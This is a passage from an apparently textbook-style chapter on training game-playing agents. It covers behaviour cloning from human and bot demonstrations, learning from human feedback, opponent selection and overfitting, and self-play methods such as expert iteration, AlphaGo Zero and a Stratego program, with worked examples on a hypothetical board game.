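The best-performing player may not be the best demonstrator for an agent that will face new tasks. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, recorded people playing a maze game. Some players saw the whole maze from above and could plan a direct route to the goal. The others, the "blindfolded" players, saw only the area immediately around them and had to explore. Both sets of recordings showed the whole maze, so the agents trained on them received the same kind of input and differed only in the behaviour they copied.

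Both clones did well on the 200 mazes in the training set. On new mazes, the clone of the blindfolded players improved throughout training, while the clone of the sighted players got slightly worse. The blindfolded players took an average of 52 steps instead of 29, so their recordings also contained more data. To rule this out as the cause, the researchers collected enough extra games from the sighted players to match the total number of steps. The clone of the sighted players still did poorly on new mazes.

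A robot experiment produced an even larger difference. People steered an arm to push a peg into a hole of the same shape, either with a normal camera view or with software hiding the hole's outline. The operators who couldn't see the shape had to feel their way in by moving and turning the peg. Zisselman and colleagues trained clones on a square and a star, then tested them on two new shapes:

| Operator's view during recording | Operators' success | Clone on plus shape | Clone on ellipse |
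|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate visual noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Severe visual noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Outline of hole hidden | 100% | 100% | 96% |

An operator who sees a star-shaped hole can turn the peg straight to the correct angle. A policy cloned from that operator learns what to do for a star, which doesn't help with an ellipse. Searching for the right angle works for both. The policy needs memory to copy this search, because it has to keep track of what it has already tried. The approach is limited under severe noise, where the operators themselves failed in almost half their attempts.

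The accompanying theorem bounds how far the clone falls below the best policy for each task. The term for generalising to new tasks is proportional to

√(I / m),

where m is the number of tasks in the recordings and I measures how much information about the particular task the demonstrator used. Halving I therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. Another term grows if the blindfold makes the demonstrator choose worse actions. The theorem only provides an upper limit, and it assumes a finite set of actions, so it doesn't strictly cover the robot arm.

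### Volunteers as judges and opponents

People can also help an agent without showing it what to do. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind asked people to watch recordings from the Playhouse and mark moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. They made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 recordings. In some of the recorded sessions, a second person took control whenever the agent was failing, then handed control back. Like the labels in DAgger, these corrections begin in states the agent itself has reached.

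If a judge marked progress between two moments in a recording, the researchers treated the later moment as better. This meant the judges didn't have to compare whole recordings, which might involve different rooms and requests. The researchers trained a network to assign each moment a value U that agreed with these judgements, much as T-REX does with ranked recordings. The agent's reward at each step was the change in value, U(t+1) − U(t).

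Starting from a clone, the agent trained on these rewards while continuing to imitate people. It reached 92% of the human success rate in live sessions and did better than the average person on some kinds of request. Agents trained on hand-written rewards did well on automated tests but struggled with real people. One limitation of the method is that the agent practiced with recordings of human setters, so it could not get an answer if it asked what they meant.

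In an older experiment, Pablo Funes, Jordan Pollack and colleagues put the game of Tron online in 1997 so that people could play against computer programs. Each player steers a vehicle that leaves a wall behind it, and the first to crash loses. The programs evolved, with the better ones surviving and producing altered copies. One population played among themselves, and the most promising programs went on to play against people.

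Self-play alone had not always worked. Funes's *Adapting to the Real Problem* and related chapters describe early trials in which evolved players stayed away from each other, moving in tight spirals until the game was a tie. This earned each player half a point but would not help against a person who attacked. *Human-Machine Coevolution* explains that programs in the online system survived according to their results against people. New programs played 18% of the games, and *Evolution as Learning* says that survivors from earlier generations played the rest.

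Langdon reports that the programs' share of wins rose only from 28% to 35% in the first two months, over 22,494 games. It passed 60% after several more months. Some of this increase could be due to changes in who was playing, but a measure of relative strength also rose. Funes concludes that self-play supplied new strategies of very uneven quality, and that selecting programs by their results against people raised the system to expert level. In *Training Intelligent Agents Using Human Internet Data*, Sklar, Blair and colleagues used the volunteers' moves to build a set of opponents of graded strength for human learners.

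### What fifty Cornerstone volunteers would provide

Suppose 50 people who have never played Cornerstone each play 20 games against the others. Each game has two players, so this produces 500 games. If a game lasts 30 moves and each move takes five seconds, the record contains 15,000 state-action pairs. Each volunteer plays for 50 minutes, so paying them all $20 an hour would cost about $830. Rotating and reflecting the board turns each pair into eight, giving 120,000, but adds no new ideas about how to play.

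Even so, the record would cover very little of the game. If rotations and reflections count as the same position, there are 10 possible positions after one move, 315 after two and about 7,000 after three. The volunteers would provide an average of 50 examples for each position after one move, but fewer than two for each position after two moves. Popular openings would repeat more often, but after a few moves nearly every position would be new. A clone would have to recognise similarities between positions, and with so little data it would probably play worse than the average volunteer.

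The volunteers would also improve as they played. If each gained 200 Elo points at a steady rate from the first game to the last, a perfect clone of all the games would play about 100 points above a complete beginner and have an expected score of 0.64 against one. Keeping only each volunteer's last five games would raise the clone's level by roughly 80 points but leave only 3,750 pairs. A longer practice period before recording would avoid discarding data.

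When people can play as much as they like, a few of them can supply a disproportionate share of the games. More than 2,500 people played Tron online, but 16 of them played at least 20,000 of the about 130,000 games. Enthusiasts like these are probably better than average, so a limit of 20 games each may exclude some of the best play.

Always choosing the clone's most probable move might make it play better than the average volunteer, or even the best one, if the volunteers' mistakes differ. It would not help much with rare discoveries. If five volunteers noticed halfway through that one stone can threaten two squares, they could use the idea in only 50 of the 1,000 individual performances. A method that takes game results into account could learn the idea's value from those games. But some strategies may take much more than 50 minutes to discover, and recordings of another 50 beginners playing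 for the same length of time would probably not include them.

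## Scripted bots as teachers and as opponents

A program doesn't need to be paid or to stop after 50 minutes. The simple Cornerstone bot described earlier completes a square when it can, blocks one when it must and otherwise moves at random. It could play the volunteers' 500 games in seconds.

An engineer can record a scripted bot's games and train a learner to imitate its moves, or have the bot label positions with the move it would play or an estimate of who is winning. Both methods train the learner to match the bot, so the ceiling argument applies. The bot can also be an opponent for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. That agent can become much stronger than the bot, but how the bot plays determines which situations the agent practises.

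In games without dice, a bot that makes no random choices plays the same game against itself every time. A thousand recordings of such a bot playing Cornerstone would give a model learning to copy it no more information than one recording. Starting each game with a few random moves solves this.

### Copying a bot that plays NetHack

The largest test of copying a bot used NetHack, a computer game from the 1980s. To win, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon, carry it back to the top and offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. Death is permanent, and each game has a new, randomly generated dungeon. A winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps.

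AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules, won a NetHack competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. Hand-written programs beat neural networks there by a factor of more than four in median score, although no entry won the game. In 2022, Eric Hambro and colleagues published a dataset that included 100,000 of AutoAscend's games, with the bot's action recorded at each of about three billion steps. They also published 1.5 million games by people, but those recordings show only the screen, not the players' actions. The bot was therefore easier to clone than people, even though the best human players were far better.

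The clones fell well short of AutoAscend. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Ulyana Piterbarg, Lerrel Pinto and Rob Fergus investigated why. AutoAscend switches between strategies, such as fighting and exploring, but ordinary recordings don't show which one is active. They changed the bot's code to log the active strategy, generated a new dataset and trained networks that chose a strategy before an action. They also tried larger networks and added reinforcement learning. Their best agent beat the median score of earlier neural agents by 127% when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when it also used reinforcement learning. It was still much weaker than AutoAscend, and they concluded that scaling up alone would not close the gap.

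Jens Tuyls and colleagues were more optimistic about scale. In work first released the same year, they trained clones of many sizes and found that both the cloning loss and the average NetHack score improved smoothly with more computation. They used this trend to choose the size of their final agents, which scored about 1.5 times the previous best. The two results are compatible. The trend follows a power law, so each further improvement requires multiplying the computation, and a large gap can remain at any practical size despite smooth improvement. Also, the better a network predicts AutoAscend's moves, the more closely it plays like AutoAscend, which won the competition without winning the game itself.

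Points are also a poor measure of how close an agent is to winning. BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, measures progress instead. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains that BALROG uses records of human games to estimate how often players who reached a given dungeon level or experience level went on to win. A new character counts as 0% and a win as 100%.

By 2026 the strongest NetHack agents no longer came from cloning AutoAscend. Kenny's *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended on September 21, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny knows of no earlier win by a language-model agent. Kenny had spent months trying to build the ideal software for connecting a language model to the game, but GPT-6 Astra wrote its own, including routines for the tedious parts of play. It could also consult NetHack's source code. Hand-written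 code had helped earlier agents too. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes one system that gives a language model ready-made functions for pathfinding and exploration, while BALROG's official agent has no tools and receives only the last 16 observations.

A few bots had won before that. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, count two wins by bots before 2020, one of which relied on predicting the game's random numbers. They consider the victories by bots and AI agents narrow because they needed lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their software-testing company, Antithesis, has a search program that can find a winning sequence of moves within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. This differs from GPT-6 Astra's achievement because a search can try many continuations of a game, while an ordinary player can't take back a move.

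### Labels from a chess engine

AutoAscend's recordings show one action per situation, whereas a chess engine can assess any move in any position. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had the engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending a twentieth of a second on each. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15 billion or so labelled moves to predict Stockfish's estimates. The transformer played whichever move it rated highest, without looking ahead.

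The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people. In a tournament among programs, however, it was about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. By the Elo formula, it would score about 0.09 points per game against this teacher. Part of the gap arises because the network receives only the current board, so it has no record of whether a position has occurred before and sometimes draws won games by repetition.

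Labels for every legal move are more informative than the moves a good player chose, because cloning those moves doesn't show the network whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost a queen. The Lichess games also contain many human blunders, so the network learned how to continue from bad positions that seldom arise when Stockfish plays itself.

An engine that is always available can also label the positions the learner reaches, as DAgger requires. The learner's small mistakes then need not compound, but the engine's skill still limits what the learner can achieve by imitation. If Stockfish misjudges a fortress (a position in which the weaker side can hold out forever), a perfect imitator will misjudge it too, no matter how many similar positions the engine labels.

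Even in a new game with no experts, a computer can label some positions more accurately than anyone can play them. When ten cells are left in Cornerstone, the players can fill them in at most 10!, or about 3.6 million, orders. A computer can check them all and label the position as won, drawn or lost with certainty. The opening has far too many orders to check, so a bot that plays the endgame perfectly may be no use for teaching the opening.

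### From copying to sparring in Blood Bowl

Blood Bowl is a board game in which two fantasy teams play a version of American football. A player may move up to 11 pieces in a turn, each in many ways, which gives around 10⁵⁰ possible turns. A failed action can end the turn. *MimicBot* (Pezzotti, 2021) notes that random play never produced a touchdown in 350,000 games. An agent that starts from random moves therefore has almost nothing to learn from. An earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning won only 70% of its games against random play and could not beat the game's scripted bot, which plays about as well as a human novice.

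Pezzotti had the scripted bot play 200 games against itself, which gave 400,000 state-action pairs, and trained a clone on them in about two days with one inexpensive graphics card. The clone won all 300 of its games against random play, but against the bot it had copied, it lost more than twice as often as it won.

Pezzotti next trained the clone with reinforcement learning against the bot, which at first ruined its play. The algorithm compares each result with a prediction of how well the agent will do, like the baseline b in the policy gradient. Cloning had never trained the part of the network that makes this prediction, so its early estimates were meaningless. The updates removed good behavior along with bad, and the agent soon stopped scoring. Pezzotti then alternated 40 updates of reinforcement learning with 40 of cloning, and after 12 million steps the predictions were good enough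 to drop the cloning. OpenAI's Minecraft agent had a similar problem and needed a penalty for departing from the cloned policy.

Finally, the agent trained for a short time against ten opponents, eight of them copies of itself and two the scripted bot. In 300 games against the bot, the successive versions had these results:

| Version | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the bot | 61 | 99 | 140 |
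| After reinforcement learning | 114 | 97 | 89 |
| After self-play | 126 | 97 | 77 |
| With added hand-written rules | 188 | 77 | 35 |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pezzotti also reports 101 wins and 98 losses for the same pairing, and when the scripted bot played itself, one copy won 112 games and the other 69. The final version is clearly better than the bot, but about half of its improvement over the clone came from rules that Pezzotti wrote by hand, such as rules for choosing between dice results and for ruling out blocks that would probably end the turn.

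The agent did learn things the scripted bot couldn't have shown it. Neither the bot nor the clone ever passed the ball, but the agent did after self-play. It also learned to defend by keeping unengaged pieces back to cut off the route to its end zone, which the bot doesn't do.

### Opponents that are too strong or too weak

μRTS is a small real-time strategy game in which each side gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other. It has an annual competition for bots, so researchers have a supply of ready-made opponents. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, trained agents without any demonstrations, first against CoacAI, the winner of the 2020 competition, and then against a more varied set of bots.

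An untrained agent that plays only the strongest bot loses every game, and it can't learn from results that are all the same. Huang and colleagues therefore rewarded intermediate steps as well. A win earned 10 points, each harvested resource 1 and each combat unit 4. With these rewards, an agent's score can improve long before it wins, but the agent may collect points for harvesting instead of finishing the game. Their best agent took about 60 hours to train on one machine and could defeat all 11 competition bots they tried. It played on a single map, and during training it always started in the same corner.

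An engineer can weaken the opponent instead of adding rewards. In Warcraft III, a commercial strategy game, the built-in opponent on its "insane" setting sees the whole map and collects double the normal income. On October 18, 2026, the Reddit user ToraxXx presented an agent that beats the opponent on this setting in 90% of games after training on one desktop computer. According to *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026), the agent trained against itself and the built-in opponent, whose income the training program kept adjusting so that the agent won about half the time.

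The policy gradient shows why half is a good target. Suppose a win earns +1 and a loss −1, and the agent wins with probability p. Its average return, which serves as the baseline, is 2p − 1. A win then has weight 2(1 − p) and a loss has weight 2p in size, so the average size of the weight per game is

p · 2(1 − p) + (1 − p) · 2p = 4p(1 − p).

This is 1 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.04 when p is 0.01 or 0.99, so an agent that nearly always wins or nearly always loses gets about a twenty-fifth as much signal from each game. Changing the income is a convenient way to control p because the programmer doesn't have to rewrite the bot's strategy for each level. The agent also practises against much the same strategy at every level.

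### Overfitting to a fixed opponent

Agents that practise against one bot can become very good at beating that bot and little else. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a simulated contest between robot arms. The organisers of the contest supplied a baseline bot. Orsula trained one agent only against this bot, and another with the same settings against a changing pool of up to 25 opponents, which started with the bot and gradually filled with earlier versions of the agent. The average scores per 15-minute match were as follows:

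| Match | Goals for | Goals against |
|---|---|---|
| Bot-trained agent against the bot | 14.5 | 0.1 |
| Self-play agent against the bot | 6.1 | 0.2 |
| Bot-trained agent against the self-play agent | 0.7 | 14.3 |

A test against the bot alone would have favoured the wrong agent by a wide margin. The bot-trained agent had presumably found shots that the bot couldn't stop. It had also practised on imagined sequences generated by its own model of the game, which Orsula had hoped would prevent such narrow learning. But that model had learned from matches against the same bot, and the imagined practice didn't help enough.

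Cornerstone is a clear example of this. The scripted bot blocks a square that needs one more stone, but it can't block two at once and does nothing to prevent such double threats. An agent that practises against it will soon discover the double threat and win almost every game. The bot makes double threats only by accident, so a move that stops one in advance hardly ever changes the result, and the agent has little reason to learn such moves. It would lose quickly to an opponent who makes double threats deliberately.

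Training against varied opponents helps, but an agent can still fail against one unlike any of them. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained agents for μRTS using a mix of scripted bots and self-play. On a map it had trained on, an ordinary agent won 55% of its games against one strong bot it had never faced and 1% against another.

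Leenders and colleagues compared it with a two-part system given the same amount of training. One part chooses a general plan from 192 combinations of commands, such as growing the economy while building heavy units, and the other, a neural network, carries out the plan. During a game, the system estimates which of its training opponents the current one most resembles and chooses a plan that worked against such opponents. It won 97% of its games against one of the two unfamiliar bots and 34% against the other, which is a large improvement. Some commands did less than their names suggest. For example, an order to attack made no measurable difference to the army's position.

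### When a bot is worth writing

The 500 volunteer games of Cornerstone would cost about $830, and another 500 would cost the same. A bot costs the price of its programmer's time, and after that more games are nearly free. A bot is therefore cheaper when an agent needs a great many games and the program can read the state of the game directly. A program can do this in board games and most simulators, but not in a kitchen. It also can't directly read what someone means by a request like "bring me something to read", which is why DeepMind paid people to produce two years of play in its simulated rooms.

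The programmer's time is also less of an obstacle now that language models can write bots. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave ten language models an hour each to write a bot for StarCraft, a far more complicated strategy game than μRTS. They could compile their code, play practice matches and read reports of what went wrong. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the best bots. StarCraft is a favourable case, since people have written bots for it for years and the models could read three simple examples. For a week-old game, a language model would have only the rulebook, but Cornerstone's rules are short.

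With a fast enough simulator, even a simple scripted bot may be unnecessary. Generals.io is an online game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture the opposing general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid dropped the behaviour cloning that earlier agents had used, and their agent still reached first place among more than 5,000 players. Their project page, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, lists 260 billion time steps of training and a simulator 10,000 times faster than before. It also reports 199 wins and 70 losses against the top two human players. Cloning a bot makes more sense where games are slow to simulate, or where random play never scores, as in Blood Bowl.

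### Blind spots that a bot passes on

A bot's mistakes are unusually hard to remove from a clone. Volunteers' blunders are scattered, so sampling from the clone at low temperature can filter them out, but a bot with a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time. Adding other bots helps only if their programmers didn't all share the same misconception.

When the Cornerstone bot moves at random, a clone has no strategy to copy. In a quiet position with 46 empty cells, the bot plays each with probability 1/46, so a clone that always plays its most probable move will choose based on small chance irregularities in the data. Such a clone could learn to complete and block squares reliably but would not learn how to open a game.

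Some bots also act on information that the learner won't have. The built-in Warcraft III opponent sees the whole map, so it can send its army to a hidden base. A clone limited to a normal view would learn to send its army to places where it has seen no sign of an enemy. The same bot can still serve as a training opponent, because the learner can play against it without access to the information behind its moves.

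A programmer can't write a rule for a tactic that nobody has noticed, but a bot can find some tactics by searching. From a position with 48 empty cells, there are 48 × 47 × 46, or 103,776, ways to play the next three moves. A program that checks them all will find that after a double threat, every block leaves another square to complete. It will then play double threats even if its programmer didn't know about them, and its games will contain a skill that the volunteers' games mostly lack. It will still miss any plan that needs more than three moves to succeed.

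## Self-play: how an agent produces its own expert moves

A bot that checks every sequence of three moves can find double threats in Cornerstone, but it misses longer plans. Searching further soon becomes impractical, because a position with 48 empty cells allows about 8.8 billion sequences of six moves.

An agent can find wins six moves away with less computation than a full six-move search. Suppose a network learns to copy the bot's judgements until it can recognise, without any search, every position that a player can win within three moves. A program that searches three moves ahead and then applies this network to the positions it reaches can find wins six moves away. A second network can learn to copy this program's judgements, which extends the next search to nine moves. Real networks copy imperfectly, so the gain per round is smaller, but each round is still ordinary imitation learning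 from a slightly better teacher that the agent has built itself.

The strongest self-play programs for chess and Go learned in this way.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named the method expert iteration. It has two parts, a fast network called the apprentice and a slow search called the expert. In the first rounds the "expert" may play badly by any outside standard, so "teacher" is a better word for it here. One round goes as follows:

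1. The network plays games against itself, and the program saves positions from them.
2. The search analyses each saved position and recommends a move.
3. A new network learns to predict these recommendations.
4. The new network guides the next search towards promising moves, which makes the search stronger.

This procedure would be DAgger with a search program in place of the human expert if it skipped the fourth step and kept the data from all rounds.

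Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. Their first expert was a Monte Carlo tree search that needed only the rules. It evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game, and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. They trained a network on 400,000 of its decisions. Without searching, the network won 87 of 162 games against the tree search.

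Ordinary imitation would end there, with a copy about as good as the original. But when the researchers used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, so for a fair comparison they also tested a plain search with twice as many continuations, which won only 56% against the original plain search. By the Elo formula, the network added about 600 points and the doubling about 40.

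The choice of training target also affects how well the network plays. A tree search tries more continuations of moves that look good, and the share each move receives forms a distribution over moves. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on this distribution and another on the single move that the search finally chose. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally often, but the first was 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equal, the search divides its continuations between them, so the first network is penalized little for preferring the wrong one. This means it can be more accurate in positions where the choice decides the game.

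The researchers also compared expert iteration with a policy gradient method, starting both from the same network. Expert iteration produced stronger play sooner and varied little between runs. Their final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program with hand-made rules for discarding bad moves, when each tried 10,000 continuations per move. A later MoHex, which was not available for testing, is about 250 points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board, so theirs may not have been the best Hex program of its time.

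### The AlphaGo Zero loop

DeepMind had developed the same idea independently and applied it to Go with roughly 100,000 times as much computation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move a, along with a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is.

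Training starts from a network with random parameters and repeats this loop:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move it runs a search of 1,600 continuations, guided by the network, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. For each position it saves the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and later adds the winner of the game.
3. The network trains on positions from the most recent 500,000 games, learning to predict both the visit shares and the winner.
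4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, with both using search. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the production of games.

During the search, each continuation starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest score,

score(a) = Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where N(a) is the number of times the search has already tried move a, N is the total for all moves, Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through a, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked well. The second favours moves that the network considers likely and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks with every visit. The search continues in the same way through the replies until it reaches a position it has not evaluated before. There the network supplies a value and a new set of move probabilities, and the program updates the averages for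 every move along the path.

A search guided by the network could easily miss a good move to which the network assigns a low probability. At the start of each search, AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities, giving the noise a quarter of the weight, so that any legal move has some chance of being tried. It also picks each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, in proportion to how often the search visited it, so that the games have different openings.

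### From a 20% prior to a 60% target

Suppose a Cornerstone position has three sensible moves, x, y and w, and we ignore the rest. The network gives x a probability of 50%, y 30% and w 20%, although w prepares a double threat several moves later. The positions the search reaches through w have an average value of 0.26, and those it reaches through x or y average 0.10. If no game ends in a draw, these values correspond to winning chances of 63% and 55%.

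With c = 1, the search begins by following the network's preferences fairly closely. After ten continuations it has tried x four times, w four times and y twice. Then the advantage of w in value starts to count for more than its low probability. After 100 continuations the position looks like this:

| Move | Network's probability | Average value | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 20% | 0.26 | 60 | 0.26 + 0.2 × 10/61 = 0.293 |
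| x | 50% | 0.10 | 25 | 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/26 = 0.292 |
| y | 30% | 0.10 | 15 | 0.10 + 0.3 × 10/16 = 0.288 |

The three scores are almost equal, as they usually are, because the search always visits the move with the highest score, which lowers that score. The target for w is its share of the visits, 60%. With 1,600 continuations and the same values, that share would be about 88%.

The network then trains to minimise

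(z − v)² − Σ t(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²,

where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, t(a) is the target for move a, and the last term is a small penalty on large parameters θ. The middle term is the penalty from behaviour cloning, except that the target is a distribution instead of one recorded move. In this position it is 1.32 before training and would fall to 0.94 if the network matched the targets exactly. If the network's value was 0.1 and the player won, the first term adds 0.81.

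In the next round, a network that has learned the targets perfectly gives w a probability of 60% from the start. If the values stay the same, another search of 100 continuations raises the target to about 85%, and the search after that raises it to about 96%.

This depends on the network's values being accurate. If the network underrates the positions that follow w, the search will try w less often, and the target may fall below 20%. Game results correct such errors because the program sometimes plays w anyway, and if it keeps winning afterwards, the network learns to value those positions more highly. In the first rounds, before the network has learned anything useful, the only reliable information comes from finished games and from searches that reach the end of a game. Accurate values then spread backwards from the endgame towards the opening.

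### Why the ceiling moves

The ceiling argument still applies within each round. A network that copies the search perfectly plays as well as the search, so Anthony and colleagues describe the search's level as an upper bound on the new network in that round. The next round has a different bound because its teacher combines the new network with another search. In their Hex experiments, later networks comfortably beat the searches that had taught earlier ones.

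Suppose a search plays 300 Elo points better than the network that guides it, and the next network loses 100 of those points when it learns to copy the search. Each network is then weaker than the search it copies but 200 points stronger than the previous network, so five such rounds add 1,000 points. Progress stops when the imitation gap, the strength lost in copying, is as large as the search's advantage. This can happen because the network is too small to learn what the search finds, or because the search no longer finds a better move than the network's first choice. In a game simple enough to solve, the latter could mean that the network plays perfectly, but it could also mean that the search is too short.

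In AlphaGo Zero, the network never caught up with the search it was trained to imitate. After 40 days of training, the full program had a rating of 5,185 in Silver and colleagues' tournament, at five seconds per move. The same network without search, always playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Part of the gap comes from the longer thinking time, since the search used in training had only 0.4 seconds per move. Still, much of the program's skill never passed into the network and has to come from a new search at each move.

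The search plays better than its network alone because it can try moves without consequences. That requires a simulator that predicts exactly what each move will do, and a clear result at the end of the game. The rules of Go or Cornerstone provide both. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, relaxed the first requirement by learning its own model of the game and using it to search.

### The same network trained on human games

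To find out what human games would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games from the KGS Go server. They gave it the same kind of search and compared it with AlphaGo Zero during a three-day training run.

The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network and 51.3% for a larger self-play network trained for 40 days. The human-trained network was also the stronger player at first, but the smaller self-play network was beating it within 24 hours.

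The network that imitated people more accurately therefore became the weaker player. A network can raise its accuracy by copying any human habit, good or bad, while self-play trains it to match human moves only where its search prefers them too. The results on predicting the winner are less clear. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at this for professional games, but their table lists a larger error for it, 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-play network.

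Because both programs used search, the comparison is a fairer test of human data than testing a plain clone would be. But the human games were by amateurs, and professional records might have produced a stronger opponent. The number of human games was also fixed, whereas the self-play program generated 4.9 million games and could have made more.

Demis Hassabis and David Silver, in a blog post quoted by Scientific American, attributed AlphaGo Zero's power to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Human data doesn't always impose that limit. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human games and had some hand-made features, beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, so starting from human games gave Master no lasting advantage, though it's hard to say whether those games or the hand-made features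 were responsible for its loss.

Self-play also produced moves that no record could have supplied. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, played some of them often for a while, and then played previously unknown variations more often. It also learned things in a different order from people. Human beginners learn about the ladder, a long chase across the board that ends in a capture, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training. A search of limited length reaches the end of a ladder only if it follows one narrow line for dozens of moves.

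### Self-play without a teacher

Self-play can also succeed without copying a search. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by estimating who would win from each position. On each turn it evaluated the position each legal move would produce and chose the best. After every move, training adjusted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the last estimate towards the actual result. This is a pure form of bootstrapping, since nearly all the targets are the network's own later estimates. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from expert play. The first TD-Gammon roughly matched it after 300,000 games against itself, and later versions with hand-made features came close to the best human players. The dice helped because they led the program into a wide variety of positions without deliberate exploration.

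AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2018, returned to the search-based loop and applied it to chess and shogi as well as Go. It trained one network continuously and dropped the 400-game test for each new version. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, an engine built on decades of human chess knowledge, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

OpenAI Five went in the opposite direction. It played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five in which each player acts thousands of times and can't see most of the map. It used neither search nor demonstrations. The agents trained by a policy gradient method, playing most of their games against the current version of themselves and about a fifth against older versions. They also earned rewards for intermediate successes such as collecting gold. In April 2019, after about ten months of training,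 they beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, though with a restricted set of 17 characters. (DeepMind's AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program from the same year, began by copying human games.)

Without a search, the agent has no better player to imitate and learns only from results. The result of a Dota match has to be credited to thousands of actions, most of which had little effect on it. A tree search, by contrast, gives the agent a detailed target for every position. The lack of such targets is one reason methods without search need enormous numbers of games.

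### Stratego on a small budget

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. More than 10³³ arrangements are possible, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. This makes Stratego a good test of self-play when most of the relevant facts are hidden, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). DeepMind made an expensive attempt at the game in 2022 but did not reach the level of the top human players.

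Expert iteration doesn't carry over easily to games like Stratego, where opponents infer hidden pieces from a player's habits. The best move in a position therefore depends on what the player would have done in other positions, which isn't the case in Go. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports the researchers' explanation that bluffing more often makes the opponent expect it, so each bluff gains less. A search that always picked the best-looking move would soon become predictable.

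Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, therefore started from random play and improved through reinforcement learning, with one network for arranging the pieces and one for moving them. Training made decisions that led to wins more likely. A penalty kept the policy from settling too early on a few choices, and the researchers gradually weakened the penalty while making the updates smaller. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then stopped learning and became easy to exploit. They also discarded moves whose estimated effect on the result was small. This made each round about 2.5 times faster and, to their surprise, improved the final level of play.

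Ataraxos searches only when it plays a real game. Another network, trained on the self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program tests its candidate moves against many such predictions. It then adjusts its move probabilities for the current decision, as it would in training, and samples a move from them. No network learned from these searches, so this isn't expert iteration. The search took 1.26 seconds per move on average in the match described below.

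The opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world rankings. They played 20 games over three weeks, and Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he could look for its weaknesses between games. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

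Ataraxos trained on 163 million games. This took 16 Nvidia H100 processors a week, and training the network that guesses hidden pieces took four more processors four days. In total, training cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos used about a thirtieth of the games and a five-hundredth of the computing cost of DeepMind's earlier program. It therefore learned more from each game, and each game cost about a seventeenth as much, partly because the researchers' simulator could process millions of moves per second.

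For a new two-player game with simple rules, these figures make self-play look attractive compared with the $830 cost of 500 volunteer games of Cornerstone. Cornerstone has no hidden pieces and a much smaller board than Go, so a search-based loop should work with far less computation than either program needed. Self-play doesn't need anyone who can play the game, but it can fail in its own ways, such as by cycling through the same strategies.

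### Copying one's own best attempts

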